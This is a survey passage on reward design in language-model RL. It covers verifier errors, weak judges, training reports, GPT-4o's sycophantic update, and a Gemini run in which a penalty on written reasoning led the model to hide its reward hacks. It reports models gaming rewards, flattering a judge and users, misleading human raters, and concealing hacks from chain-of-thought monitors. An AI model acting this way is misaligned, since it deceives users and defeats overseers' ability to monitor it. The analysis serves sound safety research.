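These results suggest that developers should pay for the best judge they can get. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reached a less demanding conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks with rubrics, using up to a dozen judges. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the results.

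Policies with 8 billion parameters trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, as the judge scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. The cheapest reasonably accurate judge came within 2.7 points on average, but the gap was 6.2 points on one HealthBench test. Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus, and across all tasks the two cheap judges saved about 99% of the grading cost. However, the team never trained a policy with Opus as the judge, so the comparison does not show how good such a policy would be.

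Training with some judges made policies worse. LFM2 24B, the least accurate judge, left the 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its starting score. Qwen3 8B also ended below its starting score when it acted as its own judge. Its accuracy does not explain this, because it agreed with the reference judges on HealthBench's hard questions about as well as Gemma 4 26B, which trained one of the best policies. Both had an F1 score, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.76.

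Much of the apparent conflict with Mahmoud and colleagues disappears because a cheap judge in 2026 is not necessarily a weak one. Plesner and colleagues' cheap candidates included GPT-OSS-120B, which was the strong judge in the other study. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B cost $0.08 per 1,000 answers and had agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on about 90% of criteria.

Plesner and colleagues were also less likely to detect hacking. Their reference judges applied the same rubrics as the training judges, so damage from an incomplete rubric would not have shown up. Their runs lasted about 100 steps, whereas the decline in the dropout experiments began after about step 200. The step counts are hard to compare, though, because Plesner and colleagues used a higher learning rate. They say they did not test specifically for biases that a policy could exploit.

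### Errors that cancel and errors a policy can find

The kind of error matters at least as much as the number of errors. Suppose a verifier misjudges a random share e of answers. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 − e and a wrong one receives e, a difference of 1 − 2e. At an error rate of 20% the difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so the signal is weaker but still favours correct answers, and the errors average out over many rollouts. At 50% the difference is zero, as with the random rewards described earlier. In an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues cite, random errors of up to 20% in the test results for programs lowered the score by only about one point.

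Now suppose the verifier is always right except that it accepts one kind of confident bluff. If 1% of the policy's answers are bluffs, the verifier is 99% accurate. But in a group of eight rollouts where the other seven fail, a single bluff gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would. Training therefore makes bluffs more common, which lowers the verifier's accuracy. As with reward-model benchmarks, agreement on a fixed set of answers may not separate these two verifiers, or may even favour the worse one. This could explain why Gemma and Qwen3 8B had such different effects despite having the same F1. A model judging itself may share the policy's blind spots, so its mistakes would be ones the policy can exploit. Plesner and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

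Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such errors spread. They divide answers into three groups: correct answers (G), wrong answers that the verifier accepts (H) and answers it rejects (N). Let s be the average direction in which the parameters have to move to make a group more likely, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Under idealised training, q grows exactly when

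(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also pushes the policy towards accepted errors. It would be positive if, say, learning to be thorough also made the policy more likely to pad its answers. It can also be negative, in which case this learning pushes the policy away from accepted errors. The second term is never negative and increases with q if the directions stay the same, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong. Whether a flaw in a verifier does harm can therefore depend on the policy being trained.

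Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record cannot show whether a verifier accepts wrong answers. Two worlds could have identical prompts, answers, rewards and gradients even though the verifier accepts only correct answers in one and some wrong answers in the other, so no calculation on that record can tell them apart. Detecting the errors requires an independent check of some accepted answers. This also limits the guarantees a method like Rubric Dropout can offer, since it adds no information about correctness. The warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found works only as long as the policy's own understanding of the rubric tracks real quality. Their runs suggest that it does, but there is no guarantee.

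In a test with a language model, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the team checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to push the policy away from the errors, 95.2% were correct. The team had designed this toy task to go wrong and had first taught the model to copy the hint in 30% of its training examples. The theory also assumes a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Still, the result suggests a modest number of accurate checks can be enough for training to succeed, even with a very bad verifier.

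### How far to trust the reference scores

In most of these experiments, the reference score comes from another language model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the models on their panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. Overall verdicts are less reliable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. They disagreed about science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%.

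Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the reference judge would shift its curve up or down but could not make it fall during training. That is true if the bias affects all answers equally, but a judge that penalises length too heavily would give lower scores as answers grew longer, even if they were no worse. The largest loss in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison was for conciseness, so some of the measured decline may reflect the judges' preference for short answers. The lower scores for factual correctness are harder to explain this way.

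The policies are also small, mostly 8 billion parameters or fewer and at most 35 billion. In the dropout experiments, which covered 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the damage showed no consistent trend with size. A more capable policy can make more real improvements, so it should exploit the judge less, but it may also find subtler errors in the judge. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves could stop holding once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model. Many runs also had no repeats, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

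### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

One experiment used questions with known answers and human judges instead of reference scores from a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a reward model scored the result. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The team then gave 35 readers three minutes to judge each story answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

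Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made people approve more answers but hardly increased the number that were correct. With a reward model made for the story task, readers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests. Wen's team concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it.

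*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by researchers who had set out to build on the work, disputes the word "ordinary". They found in the code that the policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of stories that averaged some 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy could do little except guess and sound convincing. When the critics reran the original setup, about 98% of the answers after training were the same letter. The original team replied that the limited information was deliberate, but their paper does not mention it.

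The critics then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story and added written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate for guessing. They conclude that the bugs caused the reward hacking, but their control run only partly supports this. When they reintroduced the missing-text bug into the new setup, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the full story explains the large gain in accuracy, but the hacking may have disappeared as much because of the new model or the written reasoning.

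The story experiment is therefore poor evidence about RLHF in which the reward model has the information it needs to score an answer. It is better evidence about cases where that information is missing, which may become common as models are used for work that raters have no time to check. The critique applies less to the programming result, although the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The programming reward was a deliberately shallow check, much like Moya and colleagues' verifier, which checked only two digits. The critics did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the study with human judges, so it is still unknown whether a policy trained under the corrected setup would mislead people.

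## What published training reports disclose about reward design

Controlled experiments change one part of a reward at a time, usually on a small model. A company that trains a model for release has to choose every part at once, and some companies publish their choices. When several of them make the same choice, it probably works, but it may not be the best one, because teams copy each other and seldom publish the alternatives they tried.

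Most later open recipes build on DeepSeek's report on R1, so the survey starts there. The start-up Reka described the RL behind its reasoning model Reka Flash 3.1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two much larger models, also from DeepSeek. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's next action. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detail on checking tasks and detecting cheating. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) is a launch post with only a few sentences on rewards.

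| Report | Tasks | Source of reward | Extra rewards and penalties | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Mathematics, code and logic, later general requests | Rules for reasoning, learned reward models for general requests | Format, consistent language | Learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage |
| Reka | Mathematics and code | Automatic checks | Long rollouts handled much as in *DAPO* | Rewrites multiple-choice questions, drops prompts that are hard to verify |
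| *DeepSeek-V4* | Separate experts for mathematics, code, agent work and instructions | Rules and tests, or the policy grading against a rubric | Length penalty that differs by reasoning mode | Trains the judge along with the policy, using some human annotations |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Predicting the response of terminals, search engines, phones and other environments | Rubric and rule-based check, 9 to 1 | Zero if the judge returns no valid score | Shows the judge only the extracted prediction |
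| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Mathematics, science, code, terminal and office work | Mostly automatic checks | Cost per token, no credit beyond a token budget | A judge cancels credit for cheating |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Long coding tasks, among others | Unit tests, often with a grader of the model's approach | Per-token cost in the first Inkling model | Trial of early versions on real coding work |

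### Automatic checks wherever possible

All five developers use a program to determine the reward where they can. DeepSeek said it used no learned reward model on R1's reasoning tasks because policies had exploited such models in large-scale RL, and because retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy takes compute and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek couldn't score general requests with a program, so it used learned rewards for them, but only at the end of training because it had found that longer exposure led to reward hacking.

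A program that grades answers can still reward bad reasoning. A policy that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options earns full reward a quarter of the time, so Reka rewrote such questions.

Reliable tests for software are harder to obtain. Reflection, the company behind Beam, began with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. Many of the tasks came from real changes to code repositories. An agent rebuilt the repository as it was before the change and wrote a verifier, which had to reject the old code and accept the new code. For terminal tasks, a reference solution had to earn a reward of 1 in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn 0 in all five.

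Such trials catch broken tests, but a test that works can still be unfair or too lenient. Reflection used two judges to check for these faults in software tasks. One judge searched for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject. The other wrote down what the task required before looking at the tests, then tried to build incomplete solutions that would pass. In an earlier review, a model answered three questions about each task, three times each, and a single negative answer was enough to reject the task. If each of the nine answers had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound task, the review would discard 37% of sound tasks. That is a large loss, but a developer with millions of candidates can accept it. For terminal tasks, Reflection also gave an agent a list of known reward hacks and removed every task on which the agent managed to cheat.

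The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines a good task as one with "zero noise" in its reward. Given the earlier argument about random and exploitable errors, the attempts to cheat the tests are probably more useful than the work to reduce noise itself.

Some cheats get past these measures, so during training Reflection had a judge compare each passing solution to a software or terminal task with a rubric of known hacks. Reflection extended the rubric as the policy found new ones. When the judge flagged a solution, its correctness score dropped to zero but its length penalty stayed, so it scored the same as an honest failure of the same length. This removes the gain from cheating without adding a punishment, but a short cheat that the judge catches still scores higher than a long, honest attempt that fails. The judge read only the final code. Reflection also monitored the model's written reasoning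 for signs of cheating but, like Google, kept that reasoning out of the reward.

### A policy that grades itself

For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek-V4 drops the learned reward models that R1 used. DeepSeek collected prompts with rubrics, and a generative reward model grades each rollout against the rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and RL trains it to answer and to grade at the same time.

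For the headache question, the same network would write a group of answers and then grade each one against the rubric. At other times, the network is trained on the judging itself, and its verdicts earn the reward. DeepSeek reports that a "minimal set of diverse human annotations" was enough. Presumably, a verdict earns reward if it matches the human annotation. If so, a program can check the judging by comparing the two verdicts, even though nobody can verify which headache advice is best.

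A fixed reward model's errors grow as the policy's answers move away from those it was trained on. The design addresses this by training the judge alongside the policy, so that the judge keeps up with the policy's current answers and also benefits when the policy gets better at reasoning.

It also carries a risk, since a model that judges itself may miss its own mistakes. Qwen3 8B got worse as its own judge in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, but that judge wasn't trained in judging alongside the policy, so the result doesn't settle the matter for DeepSeek. A related worry is that training will make the model mark its own answers too generously. The policy gradient does not differentiate the reward, so the update for an answer doesn't directly push the judge towards higher marks. But both jobs share the same parameters, so each update for answering also changes the judge a little, and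 only the human annotations can correct it.

*DeepSeek-V4* calls the resulting scores "highly robust" and the performance superior, but its description of the method does not compare the approach with a separate judge or an ordinary reward model. Outsiders therefore know that a leading developer found the approach good enough to use, but not how much it improved performance.

### Many experts, then one model

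DeepSeek trained no single policy on all these rewards together. For each domain it fine-tuned a model on examples from that domain, then ran GRPO with a reward suited to it. The coding expert never had to trade passing tests against pleasing a judge of essays. The previous generation, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a final RL stage that mixed the domains. In V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, which trains one student to imitate the experts on text that the student writes itself. The student minimises

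loss = Σ w_i · KL(π ‖ π_i)

where π is the student, π_i is expert i, and w_i is the weight DeepSeek gives that expert. This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty described at the start, but with the experts as reference models and no reward. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 40%, while the expert would have given it 4%. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, a strong signal to make that token less likely in that place. The student receives a correction of this kind throughout its answer, while each expert had only one score per rollout to learn from.

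Distillation has no reward to exploit, so it should produce no new reward hacks, though it should pass on any that the experts have already learned.

Lambert traces this multi-teacher method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those trained with it. Reflection used it with only two experts, one for reasoning and agent work and the other for alignment. Beam's agentic expert also provides some evidence that checkable domains can be trained together in one run. For about a quarter of its RL, Reflection trained it only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its performance on software engineering held steady. In a later phase, Reflection trained it only on software engineering, and its other skills did not decline.

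Other developers combine more of their training in one RL run. Thinking Machines credits part of Inkling 2 Small's improvement to "a large, unified RL run". Microsoft AI (2026) included helpfulness and safety training in the RL runs for MAI-Thinking-1. These two goals conflict if a developer rewards them separately, because a policy rewarded only for refusing dangerous requests does best by refusing everything. Developers have to balance the two goals in the reward if they use a joint run, or in the distillation weights if they train separate experts. None of these developers has published a direct comparison of the two approaches.

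### Nine parts rubric, one part rule

Qwen-AgentWorld's task falls between the checkable and the open-ended. The model reads what an agent has done so far, for example in a terminal, and predicts the computer's next response. The Qwen team has the real response for comparison, but demanding an exact match would be unfair, since nobody could predict a timestamp or a process number. A judge therefore scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The five scores add up to between 5 and 25. For part of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives either 0 or 25. The team combines them nine to one:

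reward = 0.9 · rubric score + 0.1 · rule score

If the ratio applies to each prediction that has both scores, a prediction that scores 4 on every dimension gets 18 points from the rubric and another 2.5 if it passes the program's check. An extra mark on a single dimension adds only 0.9 points, so passing the check adds almost as much as three extra marks.

The reward includes a rule-based check because the judge can be fooled. The policy learned to insert praise of itself into its predictions, such as a statement that every field was correctly filled in. The check is a program, so such phrases can't influence it, but it makes up only a tenth of the reward. It can decide close cases, but if self-praise raised all five of the judge's marks by one, the policy would gain 4.5 points, more than it would lose by failing the check. The team therefore also extracts the prediction from the policy's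 output, so that the judge never reads the reasoning around it, and tells the judge to require an exact match for content that is fully determined.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* is unusual in reporting two rewards that failed. In the first, the judge saw the real response and chose whether the policy's prediction or the untrained model's was closer to it. Training converged slowly because a win or loss carries little information and the judge's choices were inconsistent when both predictions were plausible. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and training hardly converged at all. The judge can only guess when a prediction is identical to the real response, so the best predictions received the noisiest rewards. Training with the mixed reward converged stably. That comparison supports the design as a whole but does not isolate what the rule contributes.

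There is no standard recipe for the mixture. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, gave automatic checks as much weight as the rubric. Their research paper covers instruction following, writing and decision support, and it combines three scores between 0 and 1:

R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

Here s_r is the rubric score, s_c is the share of code checks passed, and s_g is a judge's overall mark. Suppose an essay earns 0.75 on its rubric, passes one of two code checks on length and headings, and gets 8 out of 10 from the judge. With α at 1, the reward is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.68. If code can't check any of the requirements, s_c drops out and the formula divides by 1 + α. The team steadily reduced α during training, so the overall mark counted for less.

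The overall mark is meant to catch problems that separate criteria miss, such as an essay that meets each requirement but is incoherent as a whole, while code catches errors that judges miss. On RewardBench 2, the combined score raised the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 66% to 78%, and its accuracy on precise instructions from 34% to 54%. After RL with the combined reward, four policies gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks. Weng and colleagues also found in ablations that the three parts complement each other.

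### Format and language

R1-Zero's training included a format reward because a program has to find an answer before it can check it. Developers can now teach most of the format before RL. Reflection, for example, used a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach Beam its answer format and the syntax for calling tools.

The judge can also make format errors. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a prediction gets a zero if the judge fails to return a valid score, while the lowest valid score is 5. A good prediction would then rank below a terrible one because of the judge's error. The Qwen team tries several ways of parsing the judge's output to recover the score.

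R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. A reward for correctness alone does not discourage this, because the final answer can be right in any mixture of languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of reasoning that were in the target language. If the question was in English, reasoning that was 90% English would earn 0.9. DeepSeek accepted a small loss in performance to make the reasoning readable.

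### The price of a token

Long answers cost money and try readers' patience, so most of these developers charge the policy for length. Reflection's penalty for Beam is linear:

reward = correctness − λ · tokens

where λ is the price of a token. Reflection has not given its value. Suppose it is 0.01 per thousand tokens, and that a serious attempt at some task takes 40,000 tokens while giving up takes 1,000. The attempt costs 0.40 and giving up costs 0.01. Trying is then worth it only if the policy succeeds more than 39% of the time. If it succeeds on 20% of its attempts, training teaches it to give up.

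Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, described the same problem in an interview with Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Under a naive penalty, he said, a model "will just learn to not solve the task". Reflection's remedy was a very large amount of RL, which he said lets the model learn to be both successful and brief. According to the formula, this could work because trying becomes worthwhile once the success rate passes the threshold. But more training alone might not be enough, since a policy that has already learned to give up produces few successes to learn from.

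GRPO can make the trap worse. Without a length penalty, a group of eight failures has no effect on the policy because all eight get the same reward. A length penalty gives failures of different lengths different rewards. If seven used 40,000 tokens and one gave up after 1,000, dividing by the standard deviation gives the short one an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get without the penalty. The size of λ makes no difference because the division cancels it. A developer can avoid this by removing prompts that the policy always fails, by not dividing by the standard deviation, or by applying the penalty only to correct answers.

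*DAPO* avoids most of the problem by penalising only answers longer than 16,384 tokens. The penalty rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. This doesn't encourage a policy to give up early, but it also doesn't encourage it to shorten an answer from 10,000 tokens to 5,000.

Users want different amounts of thinking for different tasks, and developers have designed length penalties to allow for this. Beam receives a requested effort level with each task, which sets a token budget, and a rollout that uses up the budget gets no reward for correctness. DeepSeek trained separate experts for three modes of reasoning, each with its own length penalty and maximum length, then merged them. The first Inkling model takes its effort level from a system message and was trained with a penalty for each token, according to Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes*.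 Kimi k1.5, a Chinese model from January 2025, was trained with a maximum length that rose in stages. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes this as a way to reduce overthinking while still allowing long reasoning.

Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam's brevity did not make its results worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that RL improved results at any given length, but it compares Beam with the model before RL. Only a second run without the length penalty could show whether the penalty made results worse.

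### Prompts of medium difficulty

Under GRPO, a policy learns most from a prompt when some rollouts succeed and others fail. With 16 rollouts, a prompt that the policy solves half the time almost always gives a mixed group. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of a mixed group is 56%, and at 1% or 99% it is only 15%. Difficulty therefore depends on both the prompt and the policy, and developers have to keep measuring it. Kimi k1.5's team scheduled prompts by difficulty and filtered them during training. Reka dropped prompts that were too easy or had appeared in supervised fine-tuning. A policy rarely fails on a prompt whose solution it has already seen, so it has few failures to learn from.

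A task's measured success rate can misrepresent its difficulty. A task may look easy because the question gives away the answer, or hard because a website is blocked or the memory limit is too strict. Reflection checked for such causes before relying on the rate, and it had judges investigate groups in which every rollout failed. It also removed tasks that the model could answer correctly without any written reasoning.

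Reflection discarded terminal tasks that a strong model failed on all of several attempts, though it acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible. The rule is sensible because a broken task wastes compute and can teach cheating. But it also removes the tasks that would extend the policy's abilities furthest, and limits the training set to what existing models can already do. If developers generally filter this way, their choice of prompts will be part of the reason RL seems better at making abilities reliable than at creating them.

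The Qwen team found that repetitive training examples can be as harmful as examples of the wrong difficulty. A long interaction with a computer contains many responses to predict, and the team at first made several training examples from each interaction. These examples shared most of their text, and training quickly collapsed. The team fixed the problem by taking only one response from each interaction.

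Lambert says the learning signal in frontier RL comes mostly from data engineering. The Beam report fits that description, since it devotes far more text to selecting and repairing tasks than to the reward formula.

### Scores for steps or for results

A reward for the final result doesn't identify where a long attempt went wrong. Scoring each step should in principle help, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved more when a learned reward model scored its steps than when one scored only its answers.

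A year later, DeepSeek listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts for R1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people cannot label at the required scale. A learned model of step quality also brings back reward hacking. The two findings are compatible, since a reward model can guide a small policy well for a short run and still fail when a strong one trains against it for thousands of steps.

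Current reports mostly describe rewards for results, even on very long tasks. In Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and one in five training steps included at least one rollout of more than six hours, yet coding rollouts were judged on their final code. Developers have found other ways to give more detailed feedback. In many of Inkling 2 Small's coding tasks, a grader with tools assessed the model's approach as well as whether its code passed. This lets a developer reward careful work without labelling every step, but the score is only as reliable as the grader. Distillation from expert models corrects individual tokens, although RL must first produce those experts.

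Qwen-AgentWorld scores single steps because each step has a real response to compare it with. Step-level rewards seem to work where someone knows the right answer to each step, which is rare in proofs and medical conversations.

### Watching a run from outside the reward

The experiments on reward hacking depended on a stronger judge whose scores never influenced training. The training reports describe partial versions of this check. Reflection tested Beam throughout RL on benchmarks whose tasks it had kept out of training. It also had separate judges examine groups of rollouts for suspicious successes and for nearly identical code that had received different grades. Thinking Machines released early versions of Inkling 2 Small on the coding platform OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha and saw how they did on real work.

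The Qwen team built a benchmark from data sources separate from its training data. The benchmark scores predictions on the same five dimensions as the training reward, so it could detect whether a policy had memorised its training set, but not whether it lacked a quality outside those dimensions. Tracking each dimension separately, rather than only a total, showed that factuality improved most during RL, by 11.3%, but remained the lowest of the five throughout.

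A held-out benchmark is a good substitute for an independent judge on checkable tasks, but open-ended tasks need an independent judge. Developers have published much less about how they monitor open-ended tasks.

### Which choices have a comparison behind them

Only some of these choices come with a test of the alternative:

| Choice | Alternative tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language reward in R1 | No language reward | Slightly lower scores, more readable reasoning |
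| Late-starting length penalty in *DAPO* | The same recipe without it | 41% against 38% on AIME 2024 |
| Discarding all-right and all-wrong groups in *DAPO* | Keeping them | 50% against 42% on AIME 2024 |
| Rubric and rule in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Two rewards based on a yes-or-no verdict | Stable training against slow or almost no progress |
| One example per interaction in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Several examples | Training on several collapsed |
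| Step scores in *DeepSeekMath* | Scores for final answers | Step scores did better |

The gain from *DAPO*'s length penalty is about one of AIME's thirty problems, which is weak evidence that the penalty helps. Discarding uninformative groups has a larger effect, and the mechanism is clear.

Developers give reasons for their newest choices but report no such test of them. This is true of DeepSeek's self-grading policy, Beam's linear length penalty and its judge for detecting cheating, and Inkling 2 Small's grader for the model's approach. Some of these choices hardly need a test. Refusing to reward cheating is plainly right if the judge can identify it accurately, so the open question is how accurate the judge is. Self-grading does need a test, because the small-scale evidence gives reasons to expect both success and failure.

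### What the survey misses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models and disclose little about their rewards. This survey therefore covers companies that release open weights, or plan to, and may miss the methods that keep the leaders ahead. These companies also leave out details that another team would need, such as how much Beam's reward deducts for each token.

Published reports describe failed recipes even less often. DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful attempts and the Qwen team's two rejected rewards are exceptions. Suppose ten teams let a policy grade itself and the method works for two of them. If only those two publish, readers won't know that it failed for the other eight.

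Developers also borrow methods from one another. Beam uses a variant of GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced, and Reflection took its way of matching sampling and training from DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek and then others adopted Xiaomi's distillation method within a year. Agreement among six reports is therefore weaker evidence than six independent judgements would be. Agreement on automatic checks is the most convincing, because DeepSeek, Reka, Reflection and the Qwen team each describe a problem that led them to use such checks. Agreement on scoring open-ended work with rubrics is more recent, and developers may have settled on rubrics mainly because they lack a better option.

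## Reported reward failures in real training runs

Training reports mostly describe rewards that worked well enough to produce a release, but a few developers have also explained how a model learned the wrong thing from its reward. Their models are much larger than most of those in the laboratory experiments on over-optimisation and weak judges, and the first two failures described here were accidental.

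### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

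The updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks user feedback probably made the problem worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 10% of the reward, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. At 30%, the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66. Above 25%, every update pushes the policy towards flattery, although the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher. OpenAI has not published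 the weights it gave its reward signals.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe a training run that left out only the ratings.

Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company now says this was the wrong decision.

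The A/B test was a weak check on this reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. The training score and the reference score, in the terms of the laboratory experiments, overlapped. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, but nobody could quantify them.

After watching early use for two days, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It also changed its launch process so that behaviour problems, such as deception or a flawed personality, can block a release even when the metrics look good. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

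In its first statement on the sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. It would do less for someone who is happy for months with a model that endorses their bad decisions, because long-term satisfaction still measures what users like.

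### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant to stop reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and, in Google's words, "not part of any production model".

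Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by reading that reasoning would have wrongly thought the penalty was working.

These are shares of the hacks, not of all rollouts. If hacks rose by the same 26% as suspicious features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On that reading, the model hacked openly almost as often as before, but used fewer of the telltale words and added many silent hacks. The 61% is therefore a poor measure of how much open hacking fell.

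The policy gradient explains why this happens. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions the hack. In a group of eight rollouts with four honest failures, three open hacks and one silent hack, GRPO gives each failure an advantage of −0.90, each open hack +0.54 and the silent hack +1.98. Training reinforces both kinds of hack, but the silent kind nearly four times as strongly. A bigger penalty could push open hacks below honest failures, but the silent hack would still have the highest advantage, so removing the incentive requires a check that catches the hack in the solution itself.

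Google found the effect when it re-examined the existing run to estimate what training on written reasoning does. It then hid the reasoning from whatever was applying the penalty. In a comparable run after that change, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. However, the comparison covers only two runs, and the quoted passage does not give their size.

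OpenAI had produced the same pattern on purpose about a year and a half earlier. According to *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical essay, OpenAI's researchers rewarded a model for hacking while punishing it for reasoning about the hack, and it learned to hack in ways that its monitors missed. Google's run suggests that a misdirected penalty is enough to produce this pattern unintentionally.

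Anthropic has made a similar mistake more than once. The safety group Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning) that such accidents make it hard to know how current models behave. Developers might miss bad behaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that the model did not intend it. They could also pass the problem on by using one model's reasoning to start training the next. Redwood adds that Anthropic does not currently rely much on reading its models' reasoning in its risk report, so keeping that reasoning informative was not a top priority. The same accident would be much more serious for a developer that does rely on it.

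### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

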